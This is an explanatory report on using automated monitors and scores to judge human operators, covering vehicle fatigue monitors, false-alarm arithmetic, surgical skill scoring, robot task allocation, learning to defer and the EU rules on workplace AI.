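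By default, the test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. Manufacturers must separately document that the system works for a representative part of the driving population. Euro NCAP has more specific requirements: to earn points, a system has to work for men and women aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones and for a stated range of eyelid openings. If dark sunglasses or a fringe stop it from working, it has to tell the driver.

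These rules are for vehicles, so they don't apply to a camera on a hospital desk. Even some products made for vehicles don't work for everyone. Deans and colleagues quote the description of one add-on fatigue monitor, which doesn't work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. An employer who bought it would monitor younger staff better than older ones. Deans and colleagues found no independent performance data for this or any other add-on system.

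### Results in the laboratory and on the road

Published accuracy figures look much better than the legal minimum. *Accuracy–latency trade-offs and absent embedded validation in deep learning driver drowsiness detection*, a review of recent research, reports accuracy above 95% in some experiments that combined several kinds of signal. But it reports that face-based methods can lose more than 40% of their performance in poor light or when something covers part of the face. Accuracy is also misleading when drowsiness is rare, because a program that always answers "alert" is 98% accurate if people are drowsy 2% of the time.

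*Driver monitoring systems 2025* (What Car? magazine, 2025) tested the distraction monitors in six new cars on a ten-mile route. On the first lap, when the driver paid full attention, four cars gave no false alerts, an MG gave two and a Leapmotor gave three. Some of these came when the driver looked sideways before a turn or read another warning on the instrument panel. Even at an average of 20 mph, a lap takes only half an hour, so the MG and the Leapmotor far exceeded Euro NCAP's limit of one false distraction alert in 20 hours. On the second lap, a Kia warned that the driver was too tired after a single yawn. One driver on one route can't establish any car's error rate, but the test shows how much the systems differ.

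A warning also has to change what happens next. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims for Mazda cars with different packages of safety features. Cars with larger packages generally had fewer claims, but the package that added Mazda's fatigue and distraction alert brought no further improvement. The alert may have been active too rarely to help, because it starts only after about 20 minutes of fairly fast driving.

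Some drivers accept monitoring. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with a driver-facing camera, and 87% said they left the system on for all or most of their drives. However, these were private owners, and no employer was monitoring them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an operator is unfit in 2% of shifts, and that a monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those shifts. That is its sensitivity. Its specificity is 90%, which means that it stays silent in 90% of the shifts with a fit operator. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 shifts:

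- 20 have an unfit operator, and the monitor raises an alarm in 16 of them.
- 980 have a fit operator, and the monitor raises an alarm in 98 of them.

Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, or 14%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of shifts in which the operator is unfit. When it is low, reducing false alarms helps far more than detecting a few more unfit operators:

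| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 8 | 98 | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 99% | 90% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 80% | 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the chance that the operator is unfit from 2% to 14%, and silence lowers it to about 0.5%. An alarm is therefore a good reason for a colleague to call the operator and suggest a break, but a poor reason to send the operator home and an even worse reason to record misconduct.

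The hospital also has to convert hourly error rates into the chance of a false alert per shift. Euro NCAP's limit for drowsiness, one false alert every two hours, allows an average of four in an eight-hour shift. If they occur at random, 98% of fit operators would get at least one. The limit for sleep, one every 200 hours, would give a false alert in only about 4% of such shifts. The drowsiness limit is acceptable if an alert only suggests a break, but it allows too many false alerts if each one removes the operator from duty.

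A second check can filter the alarms. If it is as accurate as the first monitor and their errors are unrelated, it confirms about 13 of the 16 correct alarms and 10 of the 98 false ones, so 57% of the confirmed alarms are right. But the two checks together miss 36% of unfit operators, while the first monitor alone misses 20%. The second check should use different information from the first, because two cameras in the same dark room would probably make the same mistakes.

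Some transport companies rely on people to judge whether a driver is tired. Deans and colleagues describe Guardian, a product whose cameras send footage to trained analysts. The analysts notify the company only if they confirm that the driver was tired. The maker claims a 93% reduction in fatigue-related events but doesn't specify how it measured them.

### Scoring skill over time

Surgery is a useful test of automated skill scores because senior surgeons already rate trainees' work, and a program can learn to reproduce their ratings. Wang and Fey (2018), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural network for objective skill evaluation in robot-assisted surgery*, trained a program on the movements of surgical instruments. It sorted recordings of three practice tasks into novice, intermediate and expert with 91% to 95% accuracy. But the recordings came from only eight surgeons, and with so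 few people, a program can learn to recognise an individual's habits instead of skill. A convincing test has to use surgeons whose recordings were not used to train the program.

Good average agreement can also hide unfairness. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh et al., 2023) examines a program that rates videos of robotic operations, using recordings from three hospitals in the United States and Europe. The program sometimes rated good work as poor and poor work as good, and it made these errors more often for some groups of surgeons than for others. The researchers then trained the program to identify the parts of a video that human experts considered relevant. This reduced both kinds of bias and made the ratings more accurate.

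Small differences in error rates add up when a program assesses people repeatedly. Suppose it wrongly marks down 5% of one group's good performances and 15% of another's, and trainees must repeat the course if they get at least two poor marks in ten assessments. If the errors are independent, 9% of good trainees in the first group would have to repeat it, but 46% in the second. An employer should therefore compare how often the program wrongly marks down each group before its scores have any consequences.

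The experts' ratings are not a perfect standard either. If senior surgeons tend to undervalue an unfamiliar technique, a program trained on their ratings will undervalue it too, yet its scores will still closely match theirs. It makes sense to check the scores against patients' results as well, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

### What 36 out of 40 takeovers can show

The operator took over in time in 36 of 40 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 77% to 96%. The hospital can conclude from this record that late takeovers happen and need attention, but it cannot use the record to rank operators.

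Suppose ten operators each have a true success rate of 90%. After 40 takeovers each, chance alone would typically give the highest scorer about six more successes than the lowest. A manager who saw scores of 39 and 33 might reward one operator and retrain the other, even though they are equally good. The hospital would need about 200 takeovers from each operator to reliably distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

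More data wouldn't help if the operators faced different situations. Suppose a second operator works mainly at night, when more takeovers are hard:

| | Easy takeovers in time | Hard takeovers in time | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 29 of 30 (97%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Second operator | 10 of 10 (100%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The second operator has the better rate in both categories but the worse overall rate. The difference within each category could easily be luck. Separating easy from hard cases corrects the comparison, but someone has to decide which takeovers were hard, ideally without knowing who handled them or how they ended.

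The rate may also fail to measure skill, because the system records when the operator took control but not whether the operator then did the right thing. An operator who takes control within two seconds and steers into a trolley counts as a success. The record also omits cases where the robot should have called for help and didn't, which may be the best test of whether an operator is attentive.

A summary such as "four of 40 takeovers came late, three of them over a slow connection" is more useful than "90%" because readers can see from it what may need repair. The slow connection is an invented detail.

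### Deciding who does the next task

Some robots estimate how well a person will do a task and then divide up the work. Researchers call this estimate "artificial trust", although a robot has nothing at stake and is only estimating the person's reliability. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, distinguish it from "natural trust", their term for the robot's estimate of how much a person trusts it. They selected 101 papers on either kind that proposed a mathematical model and tested it in an experiment.

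One of their examples is a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person keeps dropping dishes, the robot offers to carry them and suggests the person fetch the cutlery.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, developed a model of this kind. The robot keeps a count of successes and failures for each of the person's actions, and estimates the chance of success as

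successes / (successes + failures)

The counts start with a few imaginary trials, as in subjective logic. Suppose the robot starts with one success and one failure for each type of object, then sees the person safely carry three of five dishes and all ten forks. It estimates the person's success rate as 4/7, or 57%, for dishes and 11/12, or 92%, for forks. If the robot itself succeeds 80% of the time with both, it should take the dishes and leave the forks to the person.

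The robot in this model also has to infer what the person wants, which depends on knowing what the person can do. If a shopper leaves a heavy box on the shelf, a robot that assumes the shopper can lift anything will infer that the shopper doesn't want it. Lee and colleagues also included the person's beliefs about the robot in the model. The calculation rewards the robot when those beliefs become more accurate, so the robot can sometimes earn more by demonstrating that it can't pick something up.

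Twenty-eight people tested the method by each completing a shopping task with a real robot. Only the person knew the shopping list, and they could not simply tell the robot what was on it. Teams did better with the new method, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more. The study supports modelling ability in a small, repetitive task where both the person and the robot can see whether an action succeeded.

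The model assumes that the chance of success depends on the action and not the situation. For the hospital's operator, a takeover on a slow connection at 4 a.m. would count the same as one at noon. The model also assumes that people consistently pursue their goal, so it doesn't estimate willingness separately. An operator may be able to take over but refuse because a second robot needs help more urgently. If the robot records the refusal as a failure, it will underestimate the operator's ability. The hospital could avoid this by giving the operator a "busy" button and recording refusals separately from failed attempts.

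A factory study in the book by Mittu and colleagues included fatigue in its model of the worker. In the laboratory, the researchers compared manual, autonomous and shared control of a robot, and concluded that shared control would improve workers' trust. But workers' trust in the robot is little evidence of whether its estimate of them was right.

### Learning when to defer

A related group of methods learns when a program should answer and when it should pass the case to a person. A simple version passes on every case in which the program's confidence is low. Learning to defer goes further and compares the two:

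defer if P(person is right on this case) > P(program is right on this case) + cost of the person's time

The later version of the planner is right for 94% of day requests and 54% of night requests. Suppose a nurse who plans routes by hand is right 90% of the time, day and night. This example ignores the cost of the nurse's time. With 900 day requests and 100 night requests, the planner and the nurse would each get 900 right working alone. If the planner handles the day requests and the nurse handles the night requests, they get 846 + 90 = 936 right. But if the nurse is right only half the time at night, because the nurse and the planner lack the same information, deferring to the nurse at night lowers the total from 900 to 896.

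Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, applied this idea to medical images. Their system learned from past cases when to accept an AI's reading and when to rely on clinicians. On data from British breast cancer screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians' readings were real but came from records, so the result doesn't show how clinicians would perform if they knew that a computer had selected their cases, or if they no longer saw any easy ones.

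Allocating tasks also changes the data that allocation depends on. Once the robot always carries the dishes, its estimate of the person's success rate stays at 57%, even if the person improves. That estimate was already uncertain, because the results from five dishes are compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 88%. In the hospital, if the planner never receives night requests, nobody can tell from its results whether an update has made it better at them. The remedy is to keep giving each side a few of the other's tasks, with a check before anything leaves the ward. This also helps operators keep skills they would otherwise rarely use.

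### Effects on the person being evaluated

False alarms are harder on operators when the same few people keep getting them. An operator who works 200 shifts a year and is fit for all of them would get about 20 false alarms from a monitor with 90% specificity. Each one may mean a phone call and an awkward explanation, and worry about the next one could make the job more stressful. Frequent alarms can also distract people from their work. In the magazine's test, the MG gave its driver repeated tiredness warnings after five minutes on the road.

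People also find ways to satisfy a monitor. Deans and colleagues report that drivers have attached weights to steering wheels to simulate hands. If the hospital rewards timely takeovers, operators can take control whenever the robot slows down, long before it needs help. Their rate of timely takeovers rises to nearly 100%, while the robot makes fewer deliveries on its own. The hospital would notice this if it also tracked how many takeovers were unnecessary.

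A late takeover looks like the operator's failure even if the design caused it. If the robot calls for help 8 seconds before it blocks a corridor, but operators need 12 seconds to understand what the camera shows, any operator would be late. The log should contain the time of the call, the connection delay and the number of robots the operator was supervising. If most operators are late in the same situation, the hospital should change the robot before retraining anyone. Bad design can also affect the monitor. The Lexus that the magazine tested repeatedly warned the driver until raising the seat brought the driver's eyes into the camera's view.

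Privacy depends on who receives the data. The European vehicle rules forbid the warning systems from identifying the driver and require them to keep only the data they need, in a closed system. However, Deans and colleagues note that the Commission's guidance on distraction warnings lets another system use the same camera if it complies with data protection law. A camera installed for safety can therefore also be used for performance reviews. The hospital should state what the camera is for before installing it, and keep its recordings away from managers who decide on pay.

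Deleting everything immediately would leave operators without the evidence they need to contest an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to save a short clip around each alarm, show it to the operator, and delete it after a fixed period unless the operator objects.

### What European law allows

In addition to the rules for vehicles, the EU's AI Act regulates AI that evaluates workers. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Act's introductory text, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and one example is detecting fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that warns of a sleepy operator is therefore not banned as emotion recognition. A camera that judges from the operator's face whether they are bored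 or enthusiastic is banned, unless the hospital can show a medical or safety purpose.

The Act classifies AI as high-risk if an employer intends to use it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to decide on promotion or dismissal. This could cover an automated skill score or a robot that assigns work based on its estimate of the operator. The employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. Workers can ask for an explanation when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them.

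The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the date in the current version of the Act. The ban on inferring emotions was already in force before this proposal.

The count of 36 out of 40 is simple arithmetic, so it probably falls outside the Act, which doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Data protection law still applies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, people generally have the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Where the law allows an exception by contract or consent, they can still contest the decision and demand that a person review it. A manager who signs every computed verdict without looking at the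 case doesn't provide a real review.

### When a supervisor or instructor should judge

A computer is better than a person at measuring something small for a long time. No supervisor can watch an operator's eyelids for eight hours or time every takeover to a tenth of a second. After an alarm, a colleague should take over the assessment, because they can ask whether the operator slept badly or has started a new medicine. That colleague shouldn't be the manager who has to fill the shift, since a manager without a replacement has a reason to find the operator fit.

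To assess skill, an instructor can give every operator the same simulated takeovers, which removes much of the problem of unequal difficulty. Ten scenarios might include a slow connection, two robots that need help at once, and a robot that goes wrong without calling for help. The computer records the times, and two instructors independently mark each operator's actions from anonymous recordings. The instructors are more likely to judge well if they have watched many takeovers and learned how each one ended. This practice meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expertise, and a ward manager who sees only the monthly percentage doesn't get it.

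An instructor should also judge the operator whenever the result could make someone lose a job or a licence, or when the operator disputes the log. Before deciding, the instructor should replay the four late takeovers with the operator, with the robot's calls and the connection delays on the same screen.
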